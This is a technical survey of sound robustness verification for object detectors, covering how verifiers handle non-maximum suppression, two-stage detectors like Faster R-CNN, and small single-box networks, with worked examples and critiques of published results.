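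The rule is exact when the score intervals are independent, because each box it keeps would have the highest score if it scored at its upper limit and all others at their lower limits. In a real network, however, the scores move together. Suppose that brightening the image raises one score from 0.60 to 0.80 and another from 0.65 to 0.85, always 0.05 apart. The lower-scoring box never has the highest score, but the rule still keeps it. A verifier could exclude it by bounding the difference between the two scores through the network, as classifier verifiers do with class scores, but it would need an extra bound for each pair of boxes.

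### Surplus boxes

Brückner and colleagues' definition of a correct detection allows no extra boxes, but the candidate check doesn't rule them out for a detector with ordinary NMS. Suppose a runway box scores between 0.7 and 0.8, and a box on a nearby road scores between 0.5 and 0.6 and doesn't overlap it. The road box can't have the highest score, so the rule ignores it, and IoUCert reports "robust" if the runway box is well placed. With IoUCert's score threshold of 0.15, NMS returns both boxes on every image in the perturbation set, so the detector is wrong on all of them by the paper's definition.

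In the appendix justifying their simplification, Brückner and colleagues acknowledge that keeping only the top box may turn such a failure into a success. They conclude that returning the top box is at least as accurate as any other post-processing. That is a good reason to build a runway detector this way, and for such a detector the verdict applies directly to the output. For a detector that returns every box left after NMS, "robust" only means that the list always contains a correct box. A "not robust" verdict still holds for that detector, because a wrong top box always makes the list wrong.

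A verifier could rule out surplus boxes with a stricter test. For each candidate and each other box, it would have to show that the other box either always scores below the threshold or always shares the candidate's class and overlaps it enough to be deleted by NMS. Only the highest-scoring candidate would then remain. The test requires bounds on the overlap between two predicted boxes that both vary with the input. IoUCert's search over 169 boxes doesn't provide these bounds, because it compares each prediction with a fixed true box. Brückner and colleagues leave the interactions within NMS to future work.

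### A safe set for the complete list

When an image contains several objects, the top box normally covers only one, so Liu, Chi and colleagues (2026), in *Certifying the Full YOLO Pipeline*, analyse the complete list. For each true box, they check whether the final list always contains at least one box with the right class and enough overlap. They call a failure "object disappearance". Surplus boxes don't count as failures under this property, but they also test a "false appearance" property, which changes only the condition on NMS.

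Their analysis starts from a region of possible network outputs, with a range for each box's position, size, score and class probabilities. They estimate the region by sampling, so their final guarantee is statistical. The reasoning about NMS is valid for any region, including one computed by a sound verifier.

They don't follow the loop step by step. Three rules describe its result:

1. Every box in the final list passes the score threshold.
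2. If a box passes the threshold but is missing from the list, the list contains a box of the same class that scores at least as high and whose IoU with the missing box reaches the overlap limit.
3. Any two boxes of the same class in the list have an IoU below the overlap limit.

For the dogs, with scores of 0.80, 0.79 and 0.60, the only list that satisfies all three rules is A and C. The list containing only B breaks rule 2, because A is missing and B scores lower than A. If A and B tie, both lists from the table satisfy the rules, so a verifier's proof based on the rules holds however the software breaks ties.

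A candidate box belongs to the safe set of a true box if two conditions hold everywhere in the output region. First, the candidate has the right class, passes the score threshold and has enough IoU with the true box. Second, no box with too little IoU with the true box can suppress the candidate. Another box can suppress the candidate if it has the right class, passes the score threshold, scores at least as high as the candidate and overlaps it enough to reach the suppression limit.

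If the safe set contains even one box, the detector always finds the object. To see this, take a safe box S and any output in the region:

1. If S is in the final list, it detects the object.
2. If S is missing, it has still passed the score threshold. By rule 2, the list then contains a box R of the same class that scores at least as high as S and overlaps it up to the limit.
3. By rule 1, R passes the score threshold too.
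4. R could now displace S, and no badly placed box can do that. R must therefore have enough IoU with the true box, so R detects the object.

The argument does not require knowing the order of the scores. It also does not use rule 3, so it applies to any post-processing that obeys the first two rules.

Given the same output ranges and thresholds, the safe set proves detection whenever IoUCert's candidate check does. If the candidate check succeeds, all candidates are well placed. These include the box with the highest lower bound on its score and any box that can outscore it. The box with the highest lower bound therefore has no badly placed rivals and is in the safe set. The safe set can also prove detection in cases where the candidate check can't. If the road box in the runway example scored higher than the runway box, the candidate check would fail, but the runway box would still be in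 the safe set because the road box doesn't overlap it. The candidate check takes less computation because it doesn't calculate overlaps between predictions.

### When the safe set is empty

The safe set can be empty even when the detector finds the object. Suppose boxes A, B and C have fixed scores of 0.80, 0.79 and 0.60, and the required IoU with the dog on the right is 0.7. NMS returns A and C, and C matches the dog perfectly. But C isn't in the safe set, because B scores higher, overlaps C by 0.54 and has an IoU of only 0.54 with the dog. A and B are too far from the dog to be in the safe set, so the set is empty even though nothing varies. The definition excludes C because of B, although NMS uses A to remove B before B can suppress C.

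A detector can also switch between two good boxes. Suppose both boxes are always well placed, but one scores 0.9 on darker images and 0.2 on brighter ones, and the other scores the reverse. With a score threshold of 0.25, one of them is always in the list, but neither passes on every image, so neither is safe.

When the safe set is empty, Liu and colleagues choose an output at which the most promising box fails, estimate whether the network can produce it, and remove a ball around it from the region if the network can't. This doesn't help with the two alternating boxes, because the network produces both kinds of output. Their algorithm could return "unsafe" if it finds an output where the first box scores 0.2, even though the second box detects the object there. Splitting the brightness range between the two cases would solve the problem. Their theorem guarantees only "safe" answers, so "unsafe"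 is best read as "not proved".

### Finding safe boxes with an optimiser

For each box $b_i$, Liu and colleagues compute the highest IoU requirement at which the box would still be safe. Let $g$ be the true box and $Z$ the region of possible outputs. The value they need is the smaller of two minima:

$$\tau_1(i) = \min_{Z} \mathrm{IoU}(b_i, g), \qquad \tau_2(i) = \min_{Z,\; n \text{ can displace } i} \mathrm{IoU}(b_n, g).$$

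Two minima determine whether a box is safe. The first is the lowest IoU the box itself can have with the object, set to 0 if the box can have the wrong class or fall below the score threshold. The second is the lowest IoU of any box that could displace it, set to 1 if there is no such box. The box is safe if both minima exceed the required IoU. Taking the smaller minimum for each box, and then the largest of these values over all boxes, gives a lower bound on the IoU the detector achieves on the object, so one computation covers every possible IoU requirement.

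For the left dog, suppose A scores between 0.75 and 0.85 and B between 0.74 and 0.84, with all positions fixed. A is a perfect match, so $\tau_1 = 1$. B can displace A and has an IoU of 0.54 with the left dog, so $\tau_2 = 0.54$. This proves detection when the required IoU is 0.5, but not when it is 0.7. The bound is exact here because B is the only box left when it outscores A.

Liu and colleagues pass these problems to the commercial optimiser Gurobi as a mixed-integer quadratically constrained program. "Mixed-integer" means that some variables may only take whole values, here 0 or 1. "Quadratically constrained" means that the constraints may contain products of two variables, such as the width and height of a box. The 0–1 variables handle the maxima and minima in the overlap formula. For example, the width of the overlap is $\max(0, E)$, where $E$ is the smaller right edge minus the larger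 left edge. To make a variable $A$ equal to this maximum, the program introduces a 0–1 variable $b$ and a large constant $M$:

$$A \ge E, \quad A \ge 0, \quad A \le E + Mb, \quad A \le M(1 - b).$$

If $b = 0$, the first and third constraints force $A = E$, which is possible only if $E \ge 0$. If $b = 1$, the second and fourth force $A = 0$, which is possible only if $E \le 0$. $M$ must be at least the largest absolute value that $E$ can take. For example, if $E$ lies between −2 and 3, $M = 3$ is enough. A smaller value would exclude boxes that the detector can predict, making the proof unsound.

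For each trial value of $\tau$, Gurobi minimizes the area of the intersection minus $\tau$ times the area of the union, the same difference that Elboher and colleagues use in place of the IoU. If the minimum is at least zero, the IoU is always at least $\tau$, and the next trial uses a higher value. Otherwise, the next trial uses a lower value. Halving the range from 0 to 1 until it is no wider than 0.00001 takes 17 trials.

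If the region is just a set of intervals for centre and size, finding the smallest IoU with a fixed true box doesn't require an optimiser, because the minimum occurs at one of 16 boxes, as in IoUCert. An optimiser is more useful for the overlap between two predictions, where both boxes vary. It can also handle a region with balls cut out, since each ball adds a constraint that keeps the outputs at least a given distance from its centre.

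The pseudocode for this step compares a box with each possible rival. It skips rivals that can't score as high as the box and computes the largest possible overlap between the box and each remaining rival. It computes a rival's smallest IoU with the true box only if that overlap reaches the limit. The largest overlap and the smallest IoU may occur at different outputs, so the result can be lower than the true $\tau_2$, but never higher. Liu and colleagues report an average of 4.9 seconds per object for the whole NMS step, which they attribute to filtering out most boxes beforehand.

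However, the printed pseudocode checks fewer rivals than the definition requires. It looks for rivals only among boxes that sometimes have the right class, and leaves out those that always do. In the dog example, all three boxes are always "dog", so the pseudocode would find no rivals, set $\tau_2 = 1$ for A, and classify the left dog as safe at a requirement of 0.7, although B can displace A. The pseudocode also gives a positive $\tau_1$ to boxes whose class may change, where the definition gives zero. These may be slips in the write-up that are absent from the actual program. The proof relies on the definition, so an implementation needs to follow the definition.

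Liu and colleagues also run a sound version of their refinement on a six-layer network from Cohen and colleagues. Such networks predict a single box, so NMS has nothing to delete. The experiment therefore doesn't test sound output ranges and the NMS analysis together.

### Replacing NMS with something easier to verify

An engineer can replace NMS instead of verifying it. *Safety-Aware Hardening of 3D Object Detection Neural Network Systems* (Cheng, 2020) does this for PIXOR, a single-stage detector that finds cars in laser scans and draws boxes around them as seen from above. PIXOR's output cells are 0.4 metres wide, so several usually report the same car. NMS would keep the highest-scoring box, which may not be the most accurate. Cheng considers a path planner that leaves a fixed buffer around each reported box. If the real car extends beyond that buffer, the planner may steer into it.

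Cheng replaces NMS with non-max-inclusion, which also starts by discarding boxes below the score threshold and selecting the highest-scoring one. It then collects all remaining boxes that strongly overlap the selected box and outputs one box that encloses the whole group. The procedure repeats until no boxes remain.

Every box above the threshold thus ends up inside some output box, whatever the order of the scores. If one of those boxes contains the car, so does an output box. A verifier therefore only has to show that the cell responsible for the car always gives a score above the threshold and a box within a fixed tolerance of the true one, without considering how other predictions rank or overlap. This is a condition on the raw output, so an ordinary verifier can check it. Cheng proves how much to enlarge each predicted box so that it contains the car whenever the prediction is within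 the tolerance. For example, if the centre can be off by 0.3 metres in one direction and 0.4 in the other, the enlargement must include more than 0.5 metres for that error, plus allowances for errors in size and angle.

With ordinary NMS this guarantee fails, because a neighbouring cell with a higher score can delete the box that contains the car.

Non-max-inclusion makes the output less precise. For the two dogs, it returns one box from 0 to 13 and another from 6 to 16 if A scores highest, but a single box from 0 to 16 if B does. Each dog is inside an output box in both cases, but the single box has an IoU of only 0.63 with either dog and doesn't show that there are two. The loss can be larger. With an overlap limit of 0.5, a box can join a group even if it is twice as wide or tall as the selected box and extends entirely to one side. If four such boxes extend left, right, up and down, the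 enclosing box has nine times the area of the selected one. Non-max-inclusion can therefore preserve a guarantee that the output contains the object while breaking one that requires an IoU of 0.5.

Cheng calls the method conservative and uses it only in a critical area near the vehicle, with ordinary NMS elsewhere. Oversized boxes and ghost objects don't count as safety failures in this design, which is for automated driving. Cheng notes that priorities differ for driver assistance such as automatic emergency braking, where a false alarm can cause a rear collision. The robustness guarantee covers only bounded changes to the features that the last part of the network receives, and only for labelled examples on which training has brought a special loss to zero. A claim about changes to the laser scan would need further bounds through the earlier layers.

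Gilg and colleagues replace NMS to get scores that match the actual probability of a correct detection. Their method adjusts each box's score according to the original score and the greatest overlap with any higher-scoring box. This removes the loop, since it doesn't matter whether the higher-scoring box survives. The adjustment still depends on rank, because when two boxes swap places in the ranking, each has a different set of higher-scoring boxes. They also discuss detectors that learn to predict one box per object and so don't need NMS, but say that these take many times more training iterations and perform worse than comparable detectors with NMS.

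*Detection as Regression* (2020) avoids encoding NMS by treating the detector and its post-processing as a black box. It runs them on many noisy copies of an image and takes medians of the resulting coordinates, which bounds how far each coordinate can move. As Liu and colleagues point out, the guarantee applies to the smoothed detector, not the original.

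## Why two-stage detectors are harder to verify

In a single-stage detector, non-maximum suppression (NMS) comes last, so its result affects only the final list of detections. Faster R-CNN also runs NMS between its two stages. The boxes that remain determine which image features the second stage processes, and a small change in the image can move those boxes or replace them with others.

### From anchors to proposals

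In Ren and colleagues' example, the backbone shrinks each side of a 1000 by 600 pixel image by a factor of 16, producing a grid of about 60 by 40 feature cells. The first network, the region proposal network (RPN), uses nine anchors per cell, in three sizes and three aspect ratios, or about 21,600 in total. For each anchor, the RPN outputs four offsets and two raw scores, one for "object" and one for "background".

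A sound verifier needs bounds on all 129,600 of these numbers, about six times as many as the YOLOv2 network outputs, but familiar methods can compute them. The confidence score depends only on the difference between the two raw scores, which bound propagation can treat as a single linear expression. The offset formulas are those of SSD with both constants set to 1, so the bounds for anchor boxes also apply here. The detector also clips boxes at the image border, which loses no precision on intervals because clipping never reverses the order of two coordinates.

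The selection of proposals is harder. NMS with an overlap limit of 0.7 leaves about 2,000 boxes, and the detector passes on the 300 with the highest scores. The second network processes each proposal separately, so the verifier only needs to know which boxes are among the 300, not their order. A box is certain to be among them if two conditions hold over the whole perturbation set:

- No other box that could score at least as high could overlap it by 0.7 or more.
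- At most 299 other boxes could score at least as high.

The second condition is stricter than necessary because it also counts boxes that NMS would delete. If 400 boxes overlap on one large object, NMS may keep only a few of them, but the count still exceeds 299. The verifier could exclude the duplicates only by proving that NMS deletes them on every perturbed image.

For YOLO, the safe set of Liu and colleagues means the verifier doesn't need to know which box survives, as long as some well-placed box always does. In Faster R-CNN, the surviving box's exact position still matters because the second network takes its features from there. If NMS might delete a good proposal 256 pixels wide, the box it keeps instead must have an IoU of at least 0.7 with that proposal. A box of the same size can meet this condition while lying up to 45 pixels to one side, almost three feature cells. Unless the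 verifier can narrow down which box survives, it has to check the second network on every crop in that range.

### Reading features from an uncertain location

The second network needs an input of fixed size, but proposals vary in size, so region-of-interest (RoI) pooling converts the features inside each proposal to the required size. It lays the proposal over the feature grid, rounds its edges to whole cells, divides the region into a fixed number of bins and takes the largest feature value in each bin. *Speed/accuracy trade-offs for modern convolutional object detectors* (2016) explains that cropping the features instead of the image avoids rerunning the early layers for every proposal.

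Ren and colleagues note that the predicted boxes are themselves functions of the input. Both the feature values and the coordinates at which RoI pooling reads them therefore vary over the perturbation set. Ordinary bound propagation covers the feature values, but it assumes that each neuron always takes input from the same neurons in the previous layer. In RoI pooling, the neurons that supply the input depend on the coordinates.

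Small uncertainties in the offsets are enough to cause this problem. For example, a verifier might bound the horizontal centre offset between −0.01 and 0.01 and the width offset between −0.05 and 0.05. For an anchor 256 pixels wide, the right edge can then lie anywhere in a range of about 18 pixels. A feature cell covers only 16 pixels, so the rounded edge may fall in any of two or three columns.

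A single row of five feature cells shows what happens to the pooled values. The verifier has computed these intervals for the features:

| Cell | 16 | 17 | 18 | 19 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature value | 0.2 to 0.4 | 0.4 to 0.6 | 0.8 to 1.0 | 0.5 to 0.7 | 1.9 to 2.1 |

The proposal always starts at cell 16, and its right edge lies between pixels 310 and 314. Dividing the right edge's position by 16 gives 19.4 to 19.6, which rounds to cell 19 on some perturbed images and cell 20 on others, so the row has either four or five cells. RoI pooling divides the row into two bins. If the row has five cells, both bins include the middle one.

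| Right edge | First bin | Largest value | Second bin | Largest value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cell 19 | cells 16–17 | 0.4 to 0.6 | cells 18–19 | 0.8 to 1.0 |
| Cell 20 | cells 16–18 | 0.8 to 1.0 | cells 18–20 | 1.9 to 2.1 |
| Either | | 0.4 to 1.0 | | 0.8 to 2.1 |

With a fixed edge, each pooled value has a range of 0.2. The uncertain edge widens the range of the second bin to 1.3. It also triples the range of the first bin, which is at the other end of the proposal, because changing the width moves the boundary between the bins. The combined intervals include values that no image produces, such as 1.5 in the second bin, and pairs of values that no image produces together, such as 0.4 in the first bin and 2.1 in the second.

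The verifier can avoid this loss by treating the two positions of the edge as separate cases. But a proposal has four edges, so there are 16 possible crops if each edge can fall in two cells, and 81 if each can fall in three. For 300 proposals with 16 crops each, the verifier has to propagate bounds through the second network 4,800 times instead of 300, before it splits anything else.

*Provable Defense Against Geometric Transformations* (2022) uses a similar technique on input images. It represents the unknown parameters of a geometric transformation as intervals, splits these intervals into parts, and takes the smallest interval that contains the output bounds of all parts. The same idea could work for an uncertain crop, but the verifier would start from intervals for the feature values instead of known pixels.

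Mask R-CNN, a later two-stage detector that also outlines each object, replaces RoI pooling with RoIAlign, which doesn't round. It reads features at exact positions by interpolating between neighbouring cells. At a point that lies a fraction $r$ of the way from cell 19 to cell 20, the value is

$$(1 - r)\,f_{19} + r\,f_{20}.$$

If $r$ ranges from 0.4 to 0.6, this value lies between 1.06 and 1.54. Rounding the same point to the nearest cell would give a range from 0.5 to 2.1. RoIAlign should therefore be easier to bound when the crop moves only slightly. However, it multiplies uncertain features by uncertain weights, with two weights per feature in two dimensions. Linear bounds on these products loosen as the ranges grow, just as they do for the area of a box.

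### What the second network adds

The second network corrects each proposal with a further set of offsets, so the proposal now plays the role of the anchor. In a single-stage detector the anchor is a constant, but here its position and size vary with the image. Write $x_a$ and $w_a$ for the centre and width of the original anchor, $t$ for the offsets from the RPN and $t'$ for those from the second network. The final centre and width are

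$$b_x = x_a + w_a t_x + w_a e^{t_w} t'_x, \qquad b_w = w_a e^{t_w + t'_w}.$$

The width is still easy to bound because the two width offsets add up. But the centre now depends on three offsets, and one of them, $t_w$, also affects the width. The exact IoU search of Brückner and colleagues relies on the centre and width having separate offsets. A verifier could still compute separate intervals for the centre and width and search the boxes they allow. The resulting bounds would be sound, but no longer optimal for the given offsets.

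The detector then applies a score threshold and runs NMS a second time, on the refined boxes. As in a single-stage detector, a badly placed box could cause NMS to remove a good one, so the verifier needs bounds for every proposal that could enter the second network on some perturbed image. With loose score intervals, there may be far more than 300 such proposals.

### Verifying one stage at a time

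The RPN on its own is an anchor-based single-stage detector with one class, "object". A verifier could try to prove that at least one proposal always has an IoU of 0.5 or more with the true box. For an image with one object, IoUCert's check of the highest-scoring box would be enough to prove this. That check is stricter than necessary, because the second stage would also receive a good proposal ranked fiftieth.

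Such a proof rules out failures in which every proposal misses the object. It doesn't prove that the class and final position are correct, and the second network could still label the crop as background. A "not robust" result doesn't show that the complete detector is not robust either, because the second network may correct a proposal whose IoU is only 0.4. Ignoring the second network may also reduce computation only modestly, because the verifier still has to bound the shared backbone. Ren and colleagues report that the backbone takes 141 of the 198 milliseconds per image in their larger model.

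The opposite approach freezes the proposals from the original image and verifies only the computation after them. RoI pooling then becomes ordinary max pooling over fixed cells. *Tightening Robustness Verification of MaxPool-based Neural Networks via Minimizing the Over-Approximation Zone* (2022) provides linear bounds for networks with this operation. Max pooling still makes verification more computationally demanding. To reduce branching, Brückner and colleagues replaced it with average pooling in the detectors they trained.

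Freezing the proposals leaves out the cases in which the crop moves. In the five-cell example, suppose the score for "dog" is 2 minus the value of the second bin, and the detector requires a score of at least 0.5. With the right edge frozen at cell 19, the score lies between 1.0 and 1.2, so the verifier reports "robust". When the edge rounds to cell 20, the score is at most 0.1 and the detector misses the dog. The verdict is correct for a network with frozen crops but wrong for Faster R-CNN. It would apply to a real detector only if the proposals came from a source that the perturbation doesn't affect, such as a separate laser scanner.

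Ren and colleagues make the same simplification in one of their training methods, which treats the proposals as fixed and ignores how the box coordinates depend on the network's weights. They found that it gave results close to those of their standard method and reduced training time by 25 to 50 percent. At worst, this approximation makes a trained detector less accurate, which testing would show, but using it in verification can produce a false proof of robustness.

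One could also change the detector so that the crops stay in place. Ren and colleagues tested several simplified versions on the PASCAL VOC 2007 dataset to measure what each part contributes. With 300 proposals from the unmodified RPN, the mean average precision, a standard accuracy measure, was 56.8 percent. It fell to 52.1 percent when they used the anchors as proposals, without the RPN's offsets. Removing NMS and passing on 6,000 proposals gave 55.2 percent, and choosing 1,000 proposals at random, without scores, gave 55.8 percent. They didn't retrain the second network after these changes, so a detector trained with them might lose less accuracy.

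Unshifted anchors would remove the uncertain crop locations, but the choice of anchors would still depend on the scores. Passing on all 21,600 anchors would remove that dependence too, but the second network would then run 72 times as often as it does with 300 proposals. The detector would in effect be a single-stage detector with a last part that takes a lot of computation. Ren and colleagues didn't test this combination.

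### Existing results for two-stage detectors

As of October 2026, three searches of arXiv and one of the wider web found no sound robustness proof for a two-stage detector. The search terms included Faster R-CNN, Mask R-CNN, RoI pooling, RoIAlign and region proposal network. These searches could have missed work that uses other terms, and a proof may be possible even if none has been published. For small perturbations and a small network, a verifier could in principle enumerate every possible set of crops. Brückner and colleagues mention no two-stage result in their survey of earlier work. Liu and colleagues, whose method covers only YOLO, call verifying complete detection pipelines an open problem.

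*Detection as Regression* gives certificates for Faster R-CNN and Mask R-CNN, but only for smoothed versions, which return median boxes over 2,000 noisy copies of an image. This method, median smoothing, uses only the final boxes, so it doesn't require analyzing the crops inside the detector. However, the original detector may lose an object on one perturbed image while the median hardly changes, so an engineer who wants the guarantee has to deploy the smoothed detector, which runs the original one 2,000 times per image.

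The certificate is also computed from random samples, so it holds with high confidence rather than certainty. Smoothing lowered the average precision of Faster R-CNN from 50.5 to 29.9 percent. Its certified average precision, a lower bound on average precision under attack, was only 1.5 percent, compared with 4.2 percent for YOLOv3. Both certified values apply to perturbations with a Euclidean norm (the square root of the sum of all squared pixel changes) below 0.36. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, a uniform brightness change of about a tenth of one grey level out of 255 reaches that limit on a 640 by 480 colour photograph.

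## Sound verification of small networks that predict one box

The simplest detectors in the verification literature take an image of one object and output four numbers, the coordinates of one box. Some also output class scores. They have no anchor boxes, score threshold or non-maximum suppression (NMS), so a proof about the box and its class covers everything the detector returns.

Cohen and colleagues tested their exact IoU bounds on two networks of this kind, one for runways seen from a landing aircraft and one for handwritten digits. The figures below come from the March 2024 version of their paper. A later version, *VerifIoU*, appeared at the 2025 Digital Avionics Systems Conference. Elboher and colleagues trained their own networks with the same architecture, which has two or three convolutional layers, then two or three linear layers, with separate outputs for the box and the class.

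| Dataset | Image size | Layers | Parameters | Class accuracy | Mean IoU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LARD (runways) | 224 × 224 | 5 | 16.9 million | only one class | 0.52 |
| MNIST-OD (digits) | 90 × 90 | 6 | 2.0 million | 98.4% | 0.86 |
| GTSRB (traffic signs) | 64 × 64 | 6 | 2.0 million | 83.2% | 0.73 |

In MNIST-OD, each image shows a single digit at a random position on a black background. GTSRB contains German traffic signs of 43 types.

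These networks are smaller than their parameter counts suggest. The box output of the runway network has 516 parameters, which matches four outputs that each have 128 weights and a bias. A linear layer that connects 130,000 image features to 128 neurons already has 16.6 million parameters, but it adds only 128 neurons for the verifier to bound. The count for the traffic sign network may also be wrong. Apart from the outputs, Elboher and colleagues list the same number of parameters for it as for the digit network, although the size of the first linear layer normally depends on the image size.

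### How many images the exact bounds certify

Cohen and colleagues count an image as certified if the lower bound on the IoU is at least 0.5. Their experiments compare three ways of computing intervals for the box coordinates, which are plain interval bound propagation (IBP), CROWN and CROWN-IBP. CROWN-IBP needs less computation than CROWN because it uses IBP for the hidden layers and CROWN's backward pass only for the output. They also compare two ways of computing IoU bounds from these intervals, their exact bounds and the operation-by-operation baseline.

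With plain IBP in the first step, they could not certify a single image. The other combinations gave these percentages of certified runway images:

| Perturbation | Limit | CROWN, baseline IoU | CROWN, exact IoU | CROWN-IBP, exact IoU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White noise | 0.0004 | 25.0 | 97.2 | 8.3 |
| White noise | 0.0006 | 2.8 | 75.0 | 0 |
| White noise | 0.0008 | 0 | 27.8 | 0 |
| Brightness | 0.004 | 77.8 | 94.4 | 0 |
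| Brightness | 0.006 | 38.9 | 86.1 | 0 |
| Brightness | 0.008 | 11.1 | 66.7 | 0 |
| Contrast | 0.01 | 69.1 | 82.5 | 0 |
| Contrast | 0.02 | 32.0 | 58.8 | 0 |
| Contrast | 0.03 | 13.4 | 38.1 | 0 |

The noise and brightness percentages all match whole numbers of images out of 36, so the test set probably had only 36 images. If so, the exact bounds certified 35 images at the lowest noise level, and the baseline certified 9.

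Both IoU methods start from the same coordinate intervals, so the exact bounds certify every image that the baseline certifies. Any additional images they certify are robust ones for which the baseline is too loose. With CROWN, Cohen and colleagues found that the exact bounds certified between 2.6 and 80 percentage points more images, depending on the dataset and perturbation. The gap was largest for digits under a contrast change, where the baseline certified 8.6 percent and the exact bounds 88.6 percent.

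Tight bounds on the network mattered at least as much as tight bounds on the IoU. At the lowest noise level for runways, CROWN with the loose baseline IoU bounds certified three times as many images as CROWN-IBP with the exact IoU bounds. If the coordinate intervals are too wide, they contain badly placed boxes, so even the exact minimum IoU is low.

Cohen and colleagues found that the exact bounds take longer to compute than the baseline, but that both take negligible time compared with bounding the network.

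### How small the certified perturbations are

If pixel values run from 0 to 1, one grey level is 1/255, or about 0.004, so the white-noise limits for runways are between a tenth and a fifth of a grey level. A camera that stores 8 bits per colour cannot record such a small change, so the perturbation set contains no other 8-bit image of the same size. Changes this small can still arise when software shrinks a large photograph, because shrinking averages several pixels into one.

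The brightness limits are about ten times as high, at one to two grey levels. A brightness change is easier to certify because it shifts every pixel by the same amount. For a neuron with weights 2 and −1, a change of $\varepsilon$ in both pixels shifts the sum by only $\varepsilon$, because the two effects partly cancel. White noise can raise the first pixel by $\varepsilon$ and lower the second by $\varepsilon$, which shifts the sum by $3\varepsilon$. The difference can be much larger for a neuron with hundreds of input pixels.

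Cohen and colleagues also analyzed a landing approach image by image, with a brightness change of at most 0.002. The lower bound on the IoU fell to 0.34 on one image. They conclude that their network is unstable when the aircraft is too far away, which is plausible because a distant runway covers few pixels. But the bound shows only that the verifier could not rule out an IoU of 0.34, not that the network ever predicts such a box. They suggest either monitoring the detector with a separate system in flight or using certified training, which optimizes the network for good worst-case bounds. Their IoU bounds take little enough computation to be calculated at every training step.

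None of these experiments rotates or shifts the image. In a commentary on *VerifIoU*, the blogger Simone Rossetti (2026) points out that if the image were rotated or shifted, the true box would have to move with the object. If a camera shift moves a 10-unit-wide object 4 units sideways and the detector follows it perfectly, the IoU is 1 with the new true box but only $6/14 \approx 0.43$ with the old one. A verifier that keeps the true box fixed would reject this detector and accept one that ignores the movement. Rotation is harder to handle because the outline of a rotated runway is no longer an upright rectangle. Rossetti proposes describing the runway by a polygon and bounding its position together with the prediction. That would require a new IoU calculation, because the 16-corner argument holds only for upright boxes.

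### Combining the runway detector with a second network

Cohen and colleagues consider a landing system designed by the avionics company Daedalean, in which one network finds the runway and a second locates its four corners in a crop around the predicted box. Kouvaros and colleagues had already verified a network for the second task, so Cohen's group combined the two sets of results by taking the smaller perturbation limit in each case.

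For white noise, they certified every image at a limit of 0.0002 for the detector, but only 0.00000001 for the second network. The combined limit is therefore 0.00000001, even though the detector's own limit is 20,000 times as large.

Cohen and colleagues themselves call this combination naive. It leaves out the effect of the first network on the second. A certified box may still move, as long as its IoU with the true box stays at 0.5 or more, and the crop moves with it. The proof for the second network covers only changes in pixel values inside a fixed crop. The same gap arises in Faster R-CNN when a verifier freezes the region proposals.

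The table lists a brightness limit of 0.006 for 80 percent success in the complete system because each network reaches at least 80 percent at that limit. But if the two networks fail on different images, as few as 60 percent might pass both.

### Looking for counterexamples as well as proofs

Cohen and colleagues' method can certify an image but doesn't search for a perturbed image that breaks the detector. Elboher and colleagues do both, using the verifier alpha-beta-CROWN on a network with the IoU test appended. Their queries check for either misdetection (too little overlap) or misclassification (too little overlap or the wrong class). For misclassification, they run each stage of the verifier on both conditions before starting the next, so branch and bound begins only if the faster stages don't resolve the query.

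They ran queries on the first 100 images of each dataset at 17 perturbation sizes, for a total of 1,700 queries per dataset. The counterexamples include predicted boxes that lie inside the true box, enclose it, or overlap only part of it. As expected, smaller perturbations led to more proofs of robustness.

The results also depend strongly on the IoU requirement. For the traffic signs, Elboher and colleagues report these misdetection counts:

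| Required IoU | Counterexamples at a limit of 0.01 | Proofs at a limit of 0.0001 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 4 | 100 |
| 0.6 | 28 | 84 |
| 0.7 | 58 | 55 |

Part of this change is due to the network's accuracy rather than its robustness. Its mean IoU on traffic signs is 0.73, so many images probably fall below 0.7 before any perturbation. Such an image is itself a counterexample, however small the perturbation limit. The runway network has the same problem at the standard threshold of 0.5, since its mean IoU is only 0.52. Unless Elboher and colleagues removed the initially wrong images, their counts of "not robust" verdicts combine fragile predictions with inaccurate ones. Counting only images with initially correct predictions would separate the two.

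They measured running time at only the five smallest and five largest perturbation sizes. Counterexamples took an average of 0.0052 seconds and proofs 0.011 seconds, excluding runs that exceeded five minutes, which made up fewer than 12 percent of the total. They don't state the hardware. The averages also describe mostly easy cases, because the difficult queries are at intermediate perturbation sizes. A tiny perturbation usually allows a quick proof, and a large one a quick counterexample.

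### Which method settles more queries

Elboher and colleagues compared their method with four versions of Cohen and colleagues' method, with a limit of five minutes per query. The first number in each cell is for digits and the second for runways.

| Method | Robust | Not robust | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline IoU | 102 / 61 | 0 / 0 | 578 / 659 |
| Exact IoU | 182 / 90 | 0 / 0 | 498 / 630 |
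| CROWN-IBP, baseline IoU | 207 / 235 | 0 / 0 | 473 / 485 |
| CROWN-IBP, exact IoU | 240 / 263 | 0 / 0 | 440 / 457 |
| Elboher and colleagues | 183 / 135 | 240 / 259 | 257 / 286 |

The last row adds up to 680 runway queries, while the others add up to 720. The paper's text gives 434 solved runway queries for the new method, 40 more than the row shows. The missing 40 were therefore probably solved, which would make either the "robust" or the "not robust" count too low.

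Elboher and colleagues conclude that their method solves about 70 percent more queries than the best competitor. This is correct if counterexamples count as solutions, but they account for the whole advantage. CROWN-IBP with exact IoU bounds proved robustness more often on both datasets, 240 times versus 183 for digits and 263 versus at most 175 for runways. The competitor might also have done better with full CROWN, which gave Cohen and colleagues their best results. The comparison leaves it out because their software didn't support it at the perturbation sizes tested.

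The appended IoU layers allow a complete search in principle, but the search often did not finish in five minutes. The method left 38 percent of the digit queries and 40 percent of the runway queries undecided. Some of these may have been provable, since the exact bounds produced more proofs without any branching.

Combining the two methods would settle more queries than using either alone. A query with a proof can't also have a counterexample, so the 240 proofs from CROWN-IBP with exact bounds and the 240 counterexamples from Elboher and colleagues concern different digit queries. Together they settle at least 480 of the 680 digit queries, compared with 423 for the best single method. For runways, they settle at least 522 of 720. A practical verifier could search for a counterexample first, then try the exact bounds, and use branch and bound only on the remaining queries.

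The reported times are harder to compare. Elboher and colleagues report averages of 2.73 seconds for digits and 1.61 seconds for runways with their own method, and about 0.01 seconds for CROWN-IBP with exact bounds. If all 257 undecided digit queries had run for five minutes, the average would be at least 113 seconds, so either the average leaves out the timeouts or most of these queries stopped early. The 0.01 seconds probably covers only the IoU step. With the baseline IoU, adding CROWN-IBP appears to reduce the time slightly, from 0.00010 to 0.00009 seconds on digits, although CROWN-IBP takes more computation than plain IBP.

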